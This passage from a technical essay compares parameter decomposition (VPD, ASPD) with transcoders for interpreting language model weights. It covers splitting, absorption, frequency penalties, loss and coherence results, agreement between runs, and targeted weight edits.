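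A simple layer shows what there is to gain. Suppose the layer returns its two-dimensional input unchanged, and inputs of length 1 are equally likely to point in any direction. Four latents, reading and writing along the two axes in both directions, reproduce the layer exactly, but almost every input needs two of them. A TopK transcoder with k = 1 may use only one. If its latents point in evenly spaced directions, its average squared error, as a share of the input's squared length, is:

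| Latents | Squared error |
|---|---|
| 4 | 18% |
| 8 | 5.0% |
| 16 | 1.3% |
| 32 | 0.3% |

Each doubling of the number of latents cuts the error to about a quarter, so adding latents always reduces it, even though the layer treats every direction alike. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a similar case, where 1,000 randomly constructed latents have a lower sum of error and sparsity penalty than the best possible pair.

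In the extreme, as Bushnaq and colleagues point out, a transcoder could give every training input its own latent. Only the limit on its width prevents this. To construct such a transcoder, suppose all inputs have length 1 and no two have a cosine above 0.9. For each input x_i with output y_i, we add a latent with read direction x_i, bias −0.9 and write direction 10 y_i. At x_i the latent's activation is 0.1, so it contributes y_i, and at every other training input its activation is 0. The transcoder then has no error and an L0 of 1, but it only lists the layer's outputs without explaining how the layer computes them.

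### Why removal in any combination prevents it

The lookup table described earlier does the same with weights. It has one made-up component for each training text, and Bushnaq and colleagues point out that we could construct these components without looking at the model's weights. If the 25.6 million texts in VPD's training run were all different, the table would have 25.6 million components.

The table is perfect as long as we always remove all the unneeded components together. But the final component, added to make all the components sum to the model's weights, counts as unneeded on every text, so we may also remove it alone. The model would then run on the sum of millions of unrelated sets of weights. Giving the made-up components a higher causal importance wouldn't help, because we would then have to keep more of them.

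As a smaller, invented example, suppose the matrix is the two-by-two identity. Its plain description has two pieces, one per coordinate, and most inputs need both. We replace them with eight pieces v_i v_i^T, where the v_i are unit vectors spaced 22.5 degrees apart over a half-circle. A half-circle is enough because opposite directions give the same piece. The eight pieces sum to 8/2 = 4 times the identity, by the formula for evenly spread directions, so the residual component Δ must be −3I.

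An input along v_1 appears to need only piece 1, which returns it unchanged. Any other input is within 11.25 degrees of some piece, so using that piece alone gives an error of at most 20% of the input's length. Taken at face value, the eight pieces halve the number needed per input. But the other seven pieces and Δ must also be harmless when we keep some of them:

| Strength of the other seven pieces | Strength of Δ | Output along v_1 (correct value 1) |
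|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | −2 |

The first three rows would pass a test that always removes the unneeded pieces to the same extent. But removing Δ while keeping the other unneeded pieces at half strength makes the output 2.5 times as large as it should be, and keeping Δ while removing the others makes the output point the wrong way. Even random masks reveal the problem. Their average output is correct, but a typical draw has a length error of about 0.96 and a sideways error of about 0.29.

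We could avoid Δ by shrinking every piece to a quarter of its size, so that the eight pieces sum to the identity. But an input along v_1 would then need seven of them, all except the one perpendicular to it. The two coordinate pieces are therefore the better description, and the masks and the importance penalty together lead training towards them. In this example, subcomponents describe what the matrix does better than latents do, because the narrow latents carry information about where the input lies rather than how the matrix treats it.

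### Absorption

Removal in any combination doesn't prevent every kind of narrowing. In a related problem called absorption, a general latent remains but is inactive on some of the cases it should cover. *A is for Absorption* (2024) describes a sparse autoencoder with a latent for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Both should be active on "short". But if the latent for "short" also writes the "starts with S" direction, the general latent can stay inactive, so that one latent is active instead of two.

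Subcomponents can do exactly the same. Let s be a direction shared by all words that start with S and w a direction for "short", with both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. The input for "short" is s + w, and for other S-words we can take it to be s. A matrix that passes both directions on unchanged is s s^T + w w^T, which also equals

s (s − w)^T + (s + w) w^T

| Piece | Output on another S-word | Output on "short" |
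|---|---|---|
| s s^T | s | s |
| w w^T | 0 | w |
| s (s − w)^T | s | 0 |
| (s + w) w^T | 0 | s + w |

The first two pieces are both needed on "short", but only one of the last two is. The last two sum exactly to the matrix, with no Δ, and the unneeded one always contributes zero, so removing any amount of it doesn't change the output. The importance penalty therefore favours absorption for the same reason that a transcoder's sparsity does. Two ReLU latents with these read and write directions would be the same two pieces.

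Unlike the directions in the eight-piece example, s and w are linearly independent. The same construction could divide punctuation into question marks, full stops and commas if each mark had its own independent direction. The requirement that pieces be removable in any combination rules out pieces that overlap because they outnumber the independent directions, but it allows a split like this one.

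Whether absorption is an error here is less clear. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) describes it as feature splitting in which one of the narrow categories is "none of the others". The resulting categories are mutually exclusive, and they describe the matrix in this example as well as the original description does. But if a later layer uses "starts with S" as a property of "short", an interpreter who looks only at which pieces are active will miss it. This problem affects both the latent and the subcomponent, so neither is the better unit in that case.

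Absorption is common in sparse autoencoders. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites average rates of up to about 0.35, which increase with width and sparsity. It also notes that one mathematical argument for absorption covers only a simple family of dictionaries and doesn't prove that the best possible dictionary absorbs. The experiments on whether VPD's subcomponents split don't show whether they absorb one another in a language model.

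### Giving each method more room

Bushnaq and colleagues tested for splitting by decomposing their model with half, one, two and four times as many subcomponents as in the main decomposition, or about 19,000 to 156,000. They counted a subcomponent as live if it was active at least once per million tokens. All four decompositions had between 6,500 and 7,000 live subcomponents, so an eightfold increase in the total changed the live count by at most 8%. Sparsity and accuracy also stayed about the same. But in per-layer and cross-layer transcoders for the same model, the number of live latents grew almost in proportion to width, from 4,000 to 32,000.

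The earlier, larger count of 9,972 subcomponents in use comes from the main decomposition, which is one of these four, but it covers all 24 matrices, including those of the attention layers, as Goodfire also explains in its shorter account of the work. It includes every subcomponent whose average causal importance is above one in a million.

The gap most likely exists because the capacity test covers only the MLP matrices, the part of the model that transcoders replace. Causal importance never exceeds 1, so a subcomponent with an average above one in a million must be active on more than one token in a million. On the same matrices, the test's rule should therefore give at least as large a count as the rule based on the average. The exception is if the test ignores weak activity, which could also contribute to the gap. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that subcomponents often have tiny, meaningless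 activations that make it hard to choose a cutoff, and they prefer counts based on the average.

They then checked whether the extra latents in larger transcoders were fragments of latents in smaller ones. They compared write directions between a small and a large version of each method, using only output-matrix subcomponents for VPD, and counted a cosine similarity above 0.5 as a match. In the per-layer transcoder with 4,000 latents, 57.0% of latents had more than one match in the 32,000-latent version, while only 2.7% of subcomponents in the smallest VPD decomposition had more than one match in the largest.

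This comparison probably overstates the difference. Even between runs of the same size, the best match for a write direction had an average cosine of only 0.48, so many subcomponents may have no match above 0.5, let alone two. The pattern was similar for cutoffs from 0.3 to 0.7, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it. Latents can also share a write direction without being fragments of one latent. For example, the three latents that make up the hat function all write along the same line.

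The flat count is better evidence because it doesn't depend on matching directions. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, the number of live subcomponents levelled off in every model they decomposed, including several toy networks and a smaller language model trained on simple stories. Something like splitting occurred in the 2025 work on SPD when the penalty on causal importance was too high. Bushnaq and colleagues found that this largely disappeared once they stopped masks from falling slightly below zero, which SPD had allowed.

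The argument that VPD cannot split pieces assumes that its decomposition passes the removal test, but the language model's decomposition passes only in part. In practice, the masks used in training still seem strict enough to prevent the runaway growth in the number of pieces seen in transcoders. This does not show that every live subcomponent is a real part of the model, but it does favour the subcomponent as a unit, because the number of pieces does not depend on how many the researcher provides.

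### When one subcomponent does several jobs

A count that stays flat could also mean that some subcomponents combine jobs that should be separate. Suppose one circuit reads direction a and writes u, and an unrelated circuit reads direction b and writes −u. Their pieces add up to

u a^T − u b^T = u (a − b)^T

which is again a single rank-one piece. If a and b are perpendicular and never occur together, the merged piece has a positive dot product in one context and a negative one in the other. This is the form of the two-role subcomponents mentioned earlier.

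As with ping-pong superposition, splitting the jobs never lowers the importance penalty. The penalty stays the same if the jobs never coincide and rises if they do. Any two pieces can merge in this way if they share a read direction or a write direction, up to length and sign. When eight rank-one matrices represent the 64 ping-pong circuits, the description of an input that uses one circuit also includes the weights of the seven others in its group.

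A ReLU latent can't represent two things with opposite signs, because it outputs zero on one side of its threshold. A transcoder would use two latents where one subcomponent can cover both signs, and if the two things are unrelated, the separate latents are better units. But opposite signs can also be related. In the second block's attention layer, one subcomponent's automatic label describes a dot product that is positive on function words (such as "the" or "of") and negative on content words. If the label is right, the model is using one scale with two ends, and a pair of latents would hide this. Another subcomponent in the same layer is labeled as heterogeneous and without a clear pattern, which could be a sign that it merges unrelated things or that the label is poor. Researchers therefore have to read examples of each sign separately before deciding whether a subcomponent is one unit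 or two.

Latents also merge, but they do so because the dictionary has too few of them, and some must each cover several features to reconstruct the data. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that this gets worse as the dictionary narrows. A wider dictionary is the natural remedy, although too much width causes splitting. Adding more subcomponents wouldn't separate merged ones, which can stay merged even when most of the available subcomponents are unused.

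### Penalising frequent use

Bushnaq and colleagues added the frequency term to VPD's loss to discourage merging. If S is the sum of a subcomponent's g^p over the N token positions in a batch, the term adds

(S / N) log₂(1 + S)

for that subcomponent. A training batch has 64 × 512 = 32,768 positions. When every g is 0 or 1, S is the number of positions where the subcomponent is needed.

| Arrangement | Positions needed, per subcomponent | Importance term | Frequency term |
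|---|---|---|---|
| One subcomponent, needed half the time | 16,384 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| Two, each needed a quarter of the time | 8,192 | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| Eight, one needed at a time | 4,096 | 1 | 12.0 |
| Sixty-four, one needed at a time | 512 | 1 | 9.0 |

Both rows in each pair have the same importance term, but the frequency term is lower for the separate pieces. In the ping-pong example, splitting eight pieces into 64 would lower the frequency term by a quarter.

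The logarithm can be derived from the precision needed to store a subcomponent. If we store its numbers with a limited number of digits, the rounding error does harm only on inputs where the subcomponent is needed, so a subcomponent needed four times as often causes four times the total harm. If harm grows with the square of the error, one more binary digit per number offsets this by halving the error. The length of a subcomponent's description therefore grows with the logarithm of how often it is needed, and multiplying this length by the frequency gives the form of the penalty. The derivation assumes that the same small error does the same harm for every subcomponent and on every input where it is needed. Bushnaq and colleagues say they arrived at the formula largely by trying alternatives.

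The penalty's weight needs tuning too. If it is too low, training tends to produce fewer subcomponents that each do several jobs. Raising it also increases the general pressure towards sparsity, so the importance penalty may need a lower weight to compensate.

The penalty can fail to separate rare jobs because it depends on how often a subcomponent is used within a single batch. Suppose a subcomponent has two jobs that each come up about once per 100,000 tokens. The two jobs rarely occur in the same batch, so S is usually 0 or 1, and the penalty is nearly the same whether one subcomponent does both jobs or two subcomponents do one each.

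The penalty also does not distinguish two merged jobs from one job that occurs in two contexts. In the absorption example, suppose a batch contains 1,000 S-words, of which 100 are "short". The original general piece is needed 1,000 times and the specific one 100 times. After absorption, the general piece is needed only 900 times. The importance penalty (before dividing by N) falls from 1,100 to 1,000, and the frequency penalty falls from about 10,630 to 9,500. The frequency penalty is meant to separate unrelated jobs, but it also adds to the pressure to split a single general job wherever independent directions make this possible.

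VPD can keep a frequently used subcomponent whole, even though the frequency penalty is highest for such subcomponents. For example, it kept two attention subcomponents in the second block that are causally important at 96.7% and 99.8% of positions and together make the model attend to recent tokens. A behaviour needed in almost every context can reasonably have one unit.

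## Comparisons on trained language models

Having few active pieces is only useful if those pieces preserve the model's performance. To test this, Bushnaq and colleagues trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on the four-block model they had decomposed with VPD. They replaced all four MLP layers with each method's sparse version and measured how much the model's cross-entropy rose.

The transcoders had about 4,000 or 32,000 latents and used BatchTopK to keep an average of 8, 16, 32 or 64 of them active per layer. They trained on 500 million tokens, while VPD trained on about 13 billion. The researchers who developed VPD ran all of these comparisons.

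### Three ways to count active pieces

A fair comparison holds sparsity equal, but sparsity depends on what counts as one piece. Bushnaq and colleagues used three different counts. To see how they differ, suppose each transcoder has 10 active latents per layer and VPD has 10 important subcomponents per weight matrix:

| Count | Per-layer transcoder | Cross-layer transcoder | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
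| Active pieces per layer (per matrix for VPD) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Active pieces that help produce one MLP layer's output, on average | 10 | 25 | 20 |
| Numbers contained in all the active pieces | 61,440 | 107,520 | 307,200 |

The cross-layer transcoder scores 25 in the second row because 10 latents write to the first layer's output and 40 write to the fourth's. The third row leaves out biases. A per-layer latent contains 1,536 numbers, an MLP subcomponent contains 3,840, and a cross-layer latent contains between 1,536 and 3,840, depending on how many layers it writes to.

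The first count favours VPD over per-layer transcoders, because a layer has two matrices and VPD can use 20 pieces where a transcoder uses 10. It also favours cross-layer transcoders, whose latents count once however many layers they write to. The second count corrects for both, but it treats a subcomponent as equal to a latent, even though a latent has less than half as many numbers. It also counts two pieces for VPD where a pair of subcomponents does the job of one latent. The third count adjusts for size, but it includes all 3,072 neuron-side entries in every VPD subcomponent, even if nearly all of them are zero, as they would be in a layer that splits neuron by neuron. None of the counts includes the large network that VPD, unlike transcoders, needs to compute causal importance.

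At equal sparsity, VPD raised the loss less than either kind of transcoder, whichever of the three counts was used. Its lead may depend on the training objective, though. These transcoders were trained to reproduce each layer's whole output, whereas VPD was trained to preserve the model's predictions, which is what the test measures. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that this is arguably unfair to transcoders.

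They also compare VPD with a published result for GPT-4. When the activations at one layer were replaced with the output of a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents, GPT-4 performed as well as it had after 10% of its training computation. The equivalent figure for VPD, with the whole model decomposed, ranges from 8% to 27% depending on the masks. But the two models differ enormously in size, and the comparison assumes that both were trained about equally efficiently.

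### Matching the objectives and changing the inputs

Bushnaq and colleagues therefore trained new transcoders to minimise the KL divergence from the original model's output, as VPD does. VPD's lead then disappeared. The best of these transcoders did better than VPD, as long as they were tested on the same kind of inputs they were trained on.

The kind of input matters when transcoders replace several layers at once. Each encoder can read the clean residual stream, as the original model computes it, or the modified stream, which includes the errors of earlier transcoders. A third option is to replace only one layer at a time. If every transcoder reproduced its layer exactly, the choice would make no difference. In practice it made a large one:

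| Method and training setting | Loss increase in that setting | Loss increase in another setting |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders, clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 (modified inputs) |
| Per-layer transcoders, modified inputs | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 (clean inputs) |
| Per-layer transcoders, one layer at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 (all four layers) |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

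An increase of 0.18 lowers the geometric mean probability that the model assigns to the correct next token by about 16%. An increase of 2.9 divides that mean by 18, and one of 3.5 divides it by 33. Cross-layer transcoders showed the same pattern.

Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that these transcoders learned to compensate for one another's errors. To see how that could happen, suppose the residual stream is a single number that starts at 1. The first layer adds 2, and the second layer adds a copy of whatever it receives, so the result is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. Now suppose the first transcoder adds only 1.5. If the second transcoder copied its layer exactly, it would receive 2.5 and the result would be 5. Training on the final result can teach it to multiply its input by 1.4, so that it adds 3.5 and the result is 6 again. But if we give this second transcoder the clean input of 3 while the stream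 still holds 2.5, it adds 4.2 and the result is 6.7. An exact copy would add 3 and give 5.5, which is closer to 6.

This is good evidence against treating a transcoder trained on the model's final output as a description of each layer. It is weaker evidence against ordinary per-layer transcoders, because each is trained to match its own layer's true output from clean inputs and so cannot correct another layer's errors.

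Such results can also arise without compensation, because a transcoder trained only on clean inputs may fail on modified ones that are unfamiliar to it. The transcoders trained one layer at a time had no errors from other layers to correct, but they also did worse together. Most of that combined increase is expected, since the four separate increases of 0.13 to 0.19 add up to between 0.52 and 0.76.

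VPD's stability also has more than one possible cause. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute it partly to subcomponents being parts of the original weights and still using the model's own activation functions. But they also point out that VPD's training masks random subsets of the matrices at each step, which covers situations much like both kinds of input. Each transcoder trained in only one setting. Training a transcoder on a mixture of settings would help separate the effect of varied training from the effect of using the real weights. VPD may have had another advantage, because its causal importances normally come from the original model's activations. If they did here, VPD selected subcomponents using the original activations even when the layers received modified inputs.

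With VPD, replacing a single layer raised the loss about as much as replacing all four, and by more than the 0.23 that Bushnaq and colleagues measured when they kept only the important subcomponents in all 24 matrices. The reason for these odd results is unclear. The test still shows that VPD is much less sensitive to the choice of inputs than these transcoders are, but it is a poor guide to how much VPD damages the model.

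### How coherent the pieces are

Even accurate pieces are of little use for interpretation if each one is active on unrelated texts. Bushnaq and colleagues measured coherence by intruder detection. They gave a language model several texts on which a piece is active and one on which it is not, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

VPD's scores improved greatly when Bushnaq and colleagues counted a subcomponent as active only if its causal importance was above 0.1. With this cutoff, subcomponents were about as coherent as latents from transcoders trained layer by layer, and more coherent than latents from transcoders trained on the final output. They justify the cutoff by showing that it raises the decomposed model's loss only from 2.94 to 2.95, which is reasonable. They varied the cutoff only for VPD, but BatchTopK already removes a transcoder's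 weakest activations.

Together with the loss measurements, this gives VPD a modest advantage on this model. Transcoders trained layer by layer had latents as coherent as VPD's subcomponents but degraded the model's predictions more. Transcoders trained on the final output could degrade predictions less, but only on inputs similar to their training data, and their latents were less coherent.

### Agreement between training runs

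Transcoders did much better on a different measure, the similarity between runs trained from different random starting points. As with VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues calculated the average cosine similarity of the best matches between runs. The transcoders in this test had about 4,000 latents, of which 16 were active on average.

| Pieces | Average similarity of best matches |
|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoder latents, trained layer by layer | 0.81 |
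| Cross-layer transcoder latents, trained layer by layer | 0.61 |
| VPD read directions (V) | 0.52 |
| VPD write directions (U) | 0.48 |
| Per-layer transcoder latents, trained on the final output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoder latents, trained on the final output | 0.35 |
| VPD parameter components (groups of subcomponents) | 0.32 |
| VPD rank-one matrices | 0.28 |

The training objective seems to matter more than whether the MLP is split into latents or subcomponents. Per-layer transcoders dropped from 0.81 to 0.44, slightly below VPD's directions, when they were trained on the final output. This is likely because a layerwise loss fixes what the latents must add up to at every layer, while a loss on the final output constrains that sum only where it affects the final output.

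Adding a layerwise loss to VPD might therefore improve its agreement. Bushnaq and colleagues trained one decomposition with an extra loss on the model's hidden activations, but the error in those activations fell only from 0.41 to 0.33. They prefer to leave this loss out because a decomposition that reproduced the hidden activations perfectly would also have to reproduce interference that doesn't affect the output.

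Weak agreement between VPD runs limits any one-to-one matching between latents and subcomponents. If a latent had exactly the same write direction as a typical subcomponent from one run, its best match in the next run would have a cosine of only about 0.48, well below the usual cutoff of 0.7. The latent would therefore have a match in the first run but not in the second, even though neither the model nor the latent had changed.

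However, a minority of the rank-one matrices could still be stable between runs. Before training, the best matches between matrices had an average similarity of 0.01. If some trained matrices recurred exactly and all the others matched only at this chance level, 27% would have to recur to give an average of 0.28. So at most about a quarter could recur exactly, unless the others matched worse than chance. It would be natural to compare these matrices with neuron features, which are latents that usually recur between transcoder runs. A researcher would have to repeat both methods several times to find the recurring pieces. Matching all the pieces from a single run of each method would mix facts about the model with accidents of training.

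### Editing the real weights

The emoticon experiment mentioned earlier tested whether an interpreter can usefully rewrite a subcomponent. Bushnaq and colleagues wanted the model to complete every emoticon as a surprised face, such as ":o", without changing its other behavior. They could not simply make "o" more likely after every colon, because colons have many other uses.

They found six subcomponents in the third block's MLP output matrix that were active mainly on the first characters of emoticons, and chose one of them. They kept its read direction V and replaced its write direction U with

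−α u_o / ‖u_o‖

where u_o is the direction in the residual stream that makes the model predict "o", and α sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign cancels the subcomponent's negative dot product on emoticons. With α = 3 and a dot product of −2, for example, the edited subcomponent adds 6 units in the direction of "o". Where the dot product is near zero, it adds almost nothing.

For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues trained low-rank adapters (LoRAs), a standard fine-tuning method that adds a small trained matrix to an existing weight matrix. They applied the adapters to the same matrix and trained them to predict "o" after the start of an emoticon, with a penalty for changing other predictions. They then compared how much each method changed predictions on the 20 tokens before and after an emoticon, and on text in general, at the same probability of "o".

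Adapters trained on 10 examples did better than the manual edit near emoticons but worse on text in general. Adapters trained on 947 examples did better on both. The manual edit needed no additional training examples, but the decomposition it relied on had needed billions of tokens. The adapters also depended partly on VPD, because their training examples came from places where the chosen subcomponent was causally important.

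Bushnaq and colleagues call the result very preliminary and say they chose this task because a few subcomponents seemed to be involved only in it. They used the first interpretable editing technique they tried, and suspect that a write direction chosen to avoid disturbing the last block would have fewer side effects. The experiment shows that someone can use a subcomponent's apparent role to plan an edit that has the intended effect. It didn't include a transcoder, so it doesn't show that subcomponents are better than latents for changing a model's behaviour. With a transcoder, we could add the "o" direction whenever an emoticon latent was active, but this would attach a new part to the model instead of changing an existing one.

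A simpler experiment removed subcomponents without rewriting them. In the earlier example of "<u, v", the model gives the closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547. Judging by their connections, two MLP output subcomponents, in the third and fourth blocks, seemed to favour this bracket. Removing one lowered the probability to 0.158, removing the other to 0.243, and removing both to 0.046. The model then favoured other closing marks, which suggests it still detected an open bracket but no longer identified which kind.

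The same example shows why reproducing an output isn't enough. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for a small set of subcomponents that could make this one prediction. A set of 14 was enough when they completely removed the others, but it failed under adversarial masks. Completely removing the unneeded subcomponents can also give the wrong answer about which of the remaining ones matter, even when the set contains the right ones. When they removed the second block's attention output subcomponents at the final token, the probability of the bracket fell from 0.547 to 0.015 in the full model. In a larger set that they had found using adversarial masks, it fell to 0.021 when they kept those masks, but stayed at almost 1 when they removed the unneeded subcomponents entirely.

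### Tying subcomponents to activation features

In September 2026, Cao and colleagues, who work at the University of Florida, tested VPD on larger models against a method of their own. Their method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), builds each component from a read vector v, a gate g and a write vector u. The component adds

g (v · x) u

to the output of its matrix. This is also the formula for a subcomponent scaled by its causal importance. The difference lies in how the method determines the gate.

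Cao and colleagues start from the idea that a component should be connected to only a few features of the model's activations. They define a component's effect on a later feature as how much removing the component changes the feature's activation, and an earlier feature's effect on a component as how much removing the feature changes the component's gate. Ideally, training would penalise the total size of these effects, but with 24,576 components and as many features, that would mean testing about 604 million pairs at every step.

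ASPD avoids this by giving each component its own feature. An encoder like that of a sparse autoencoder reads the residual stream and uses BatchTopK to keep an average of 32 latents active. The gate of component c is 1 when latent c is active and 0 otherwise. Training minimises both the error in reproducing the matrix's output from the components that are switched on and the error in reconstructing the residual stream from the latents through a separate decoder. Reconstructing the residual stream is meant to make each latent represent a feature that the model's activations contain.

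A transcoder that imitates a single matrix uses one vector both to decide whether a latent is active and to set its strength, while ASPD uses a separate vector for each. Suppose the encoder and the matrix receive the same vector x = (2, 1), the encoder row is (1, 0) with a threshold of 1, and the component has v = (1, −3) and u = (0, 2). The encoder row's dot product with x is 2, which is above the threshold, so the component is active. The dot product of v with x is −1, so the component contributes −u = (0, −2), whereas a ReLU latent can only contribute non-negative multiples of its write direction.

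However, ASPD leaves out the two requirements that set VPD apart. Its components need not sum to the weight matrix, and training does not check whether keeping any combination of the unneeded ones would change the output. The components approximate what the matrix does to the activations, as transcoder latents do, so despite its name ASPD is closer to a transcoder than to VPD.

### Results on larger models

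Cao and colleagues applied ASPD, single-matrix transcoders and VPD to one matrix in each of three models: the MLP input matrix of GPT-2 small's first layer, an MLP output matrix of Gemma 2 2B, and an attention output matrix of Qwen-3-8B. They trained each method on 2 billion tokens.

| Measure | Model | ASPD | Transcoder | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder detection (chance is 0.20) | GPT-2 small | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
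| | Gemma 2 2B | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| | Qwen-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Overlap between components (lower is better) | GPT-2 small | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| | Gemma 2 2B | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| | Qwen-3-8B | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Similarity of meaning to the affected feature (chance is 0) | GPT-2 small | 1.02 | 0.94 | 0.31 |
| | Gemma 2 2B | 0.30 | 0.27 | −0.02 |
| | Qwen-3-8B | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.17 |
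| Precision of edits (a random edit scores 1) | GPT-2 small | 3.1 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| | Gemma 2 2B | 2.7 | 4.3 | 0.5 |
| | Qwen-3-8B | 6.7 | 2.5 | 0.9 |

Overlap is the number of token types on which two components are both active, divided by the number on which at least one is active. A value of 0.44 means many of VPD's components for Gemma were active on much the same words.

ASPD and the transcoders performed about equally on Qwen, except on the edits. ASPD's clearest advantage in coherence was on Gemma's MLP output matrix, where the transcoder's encoder had to take the neurons' activations as input. ASPD's encoder took the residual stream as input instead, which may explain part of the gap.

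VPD did worst almost everywhere, and on the two larger models its components were hardly more coherent than chance. When Cao and colleagues applied the cutoff of 0.1 for causal importance, VPD's intruder score rose to 0.53 on GPT-2 small, almost the same as the transcoder's 0.54, but reached only 0.22 on Gemma and 0.26 on Qwen. The two groups of researchers therefore agree that VPD's subcomponents can be about as coherent as latents in a small model, though Cao and colleagues did not find this in larger ones.

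That may reflect Cao and colleagues' settings as well as the method. Bushnaq and colleagues say the importance penalty and learning rates usually need new values for each new model, but Cao and colleagues used the same values for VPD on all three models. They also gave VPD 24,576 subcomponents for GPT-2's input matrix, eight times as many as Bushnaq and colleagues used for a matrix of the same shape. Bushnaq and colleagues recommend providing no more than about twice as many subcomponents as needed. Cao and colleagues tried two changes to help VPD. Adjusting the importance penalty automatically during training made little difference. Adding a loss on the matrix's own output raised the filtered intruder scores to 0.38 on Gemma and 0.34 on Qwen, but lowered the score on GPT-2 to 0.41.

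### What the edits measured

For the editing test, Cao and colleagues chose target features from the same sparse autoencoders they used to compare meanings. They found the components with the largest estimated effect on a target, subtracted those components from the weight matrix, and measured what share of the resulting change was in the target. The scores in the table are this share divided by the share for randomly chosen components.

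The shares behind these scores were small. On Qwen, 5.3% of the total change fell on the target feature for ASPD, 5.0% for the transcoder and 2.0% for VPD. Removing the chosen components was about as precise for ASPD as for the transcoder, so ASPD scored higher (6.7 against 2.5) mainly because removing random components was less precise for ASPD.

The test also counted changes only on tokens where a target feature was active. Subtracting a component changes the matrix on every token, including those where its gate would be closed, so an edit could do damage on other tokens without affecting its score. The emoticon experiment, by contrast, measured changes on text in general. The reference sparse autoencoder used the same sparsity rule as ASPD and the transcoders, which may have favoured both over VPD.

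Even so, VPD's scores count against the claim that dividing the real weights makes edits more predictable. Latents that need not be parts of the matrix gave more precise edits to it than VPD's subcomponents, which are trained to sum to the matrix. However, the edits concerned features in a matrix's output, whereas VPD trains its subcomponents to preserve the model's final predictions.

### Adding VPD's requirements to a transcoder

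Cao and colleagues also ran an experiment directly relevant to why latents and subcomponents differ. They added VPD's losses one at a time to their single-matrix transcoders. The first loss penalised latents whose rank-one matrices did not sum to the weight matrix. The second loss penalised changes in the model's output when randomly chosen inactive latents were present.

| Intruder detection | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen-3-8B |
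|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| With the loss on the sum | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| With the loss on random removal | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

Both losses made the latents less coherent, and the second brought their coherence close to chance. This fits the argument that latents can be narrow and easy to recognise partly because nothing requires them to fit together as weights. But with the loss on the sum, the latents for GPT-2 matched the meaning of their features slightly better, and edits to single features of Qwen stayed about as precise.

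The experiment can't show whether a better-trained transcoder could meet both requirements and stay coherent. The removal requirement may also be much harder for a transcoder to meet, because a single dot product determines whether each latent is active, whereas VPD uses a large network to determine which components are active. Cao and colleagues still think the requirement has value, because it discourages splitting and should make components easier to edit independently. They left it out of ASPD because of its effect on their transcoders and the mixed results for VPD.

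### Larger circuits and a common starting point

Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small with ASPD, using 442,368 components in total. They looked for a circuit that earlier researchers had traced to particular attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary", partly because some heads detect that "John" has already appeared twice and stop later heads from copying it. ASPD found components in these heads that are active on names and on repeated words. Removing one query component and one key component from the weights largely suppressed the attention that prevents the copying. Some components were broader than the circuit would suggest, such as one that represented a token after any name, not just after "John".

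This shows that components tied to activation features can lead researchers to a known mechanism in the weights. The result is weaker evidence that the method would reveal an unknown mechanism, because Cao and colleagues knew what to look for. They did not run the same search with VPD or transcoders.

Differences in starting values, training data and tuning make all these comparisons hard to interpret. In *Brain Dump on Parameter Decompositions, Transcoders, etc*, the blogger guydar proposes starting both kinds of method from the model's own weights. For a transcoder, this would mean copying each neuron several times, scaling the copies down so that together they equal the original, and adding a little noise so that training can separate them. For gated layers, guydar points out that the model already has something like the form that SPD uses. With a SiLU gate, a neuron's activation is σ(p)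 p q, where p and q are its two dot products. The factor σ(p) lies between 0 and 1, like a causal importance.

The post describes these ideas as untested. In the transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski started from neuron directions, most latents stayed close to those neurons. If a transcoder and a parameter decomposition both started from the neurons and produced matching pieces, researchers would still have to rule out the shared starting point as the cause.
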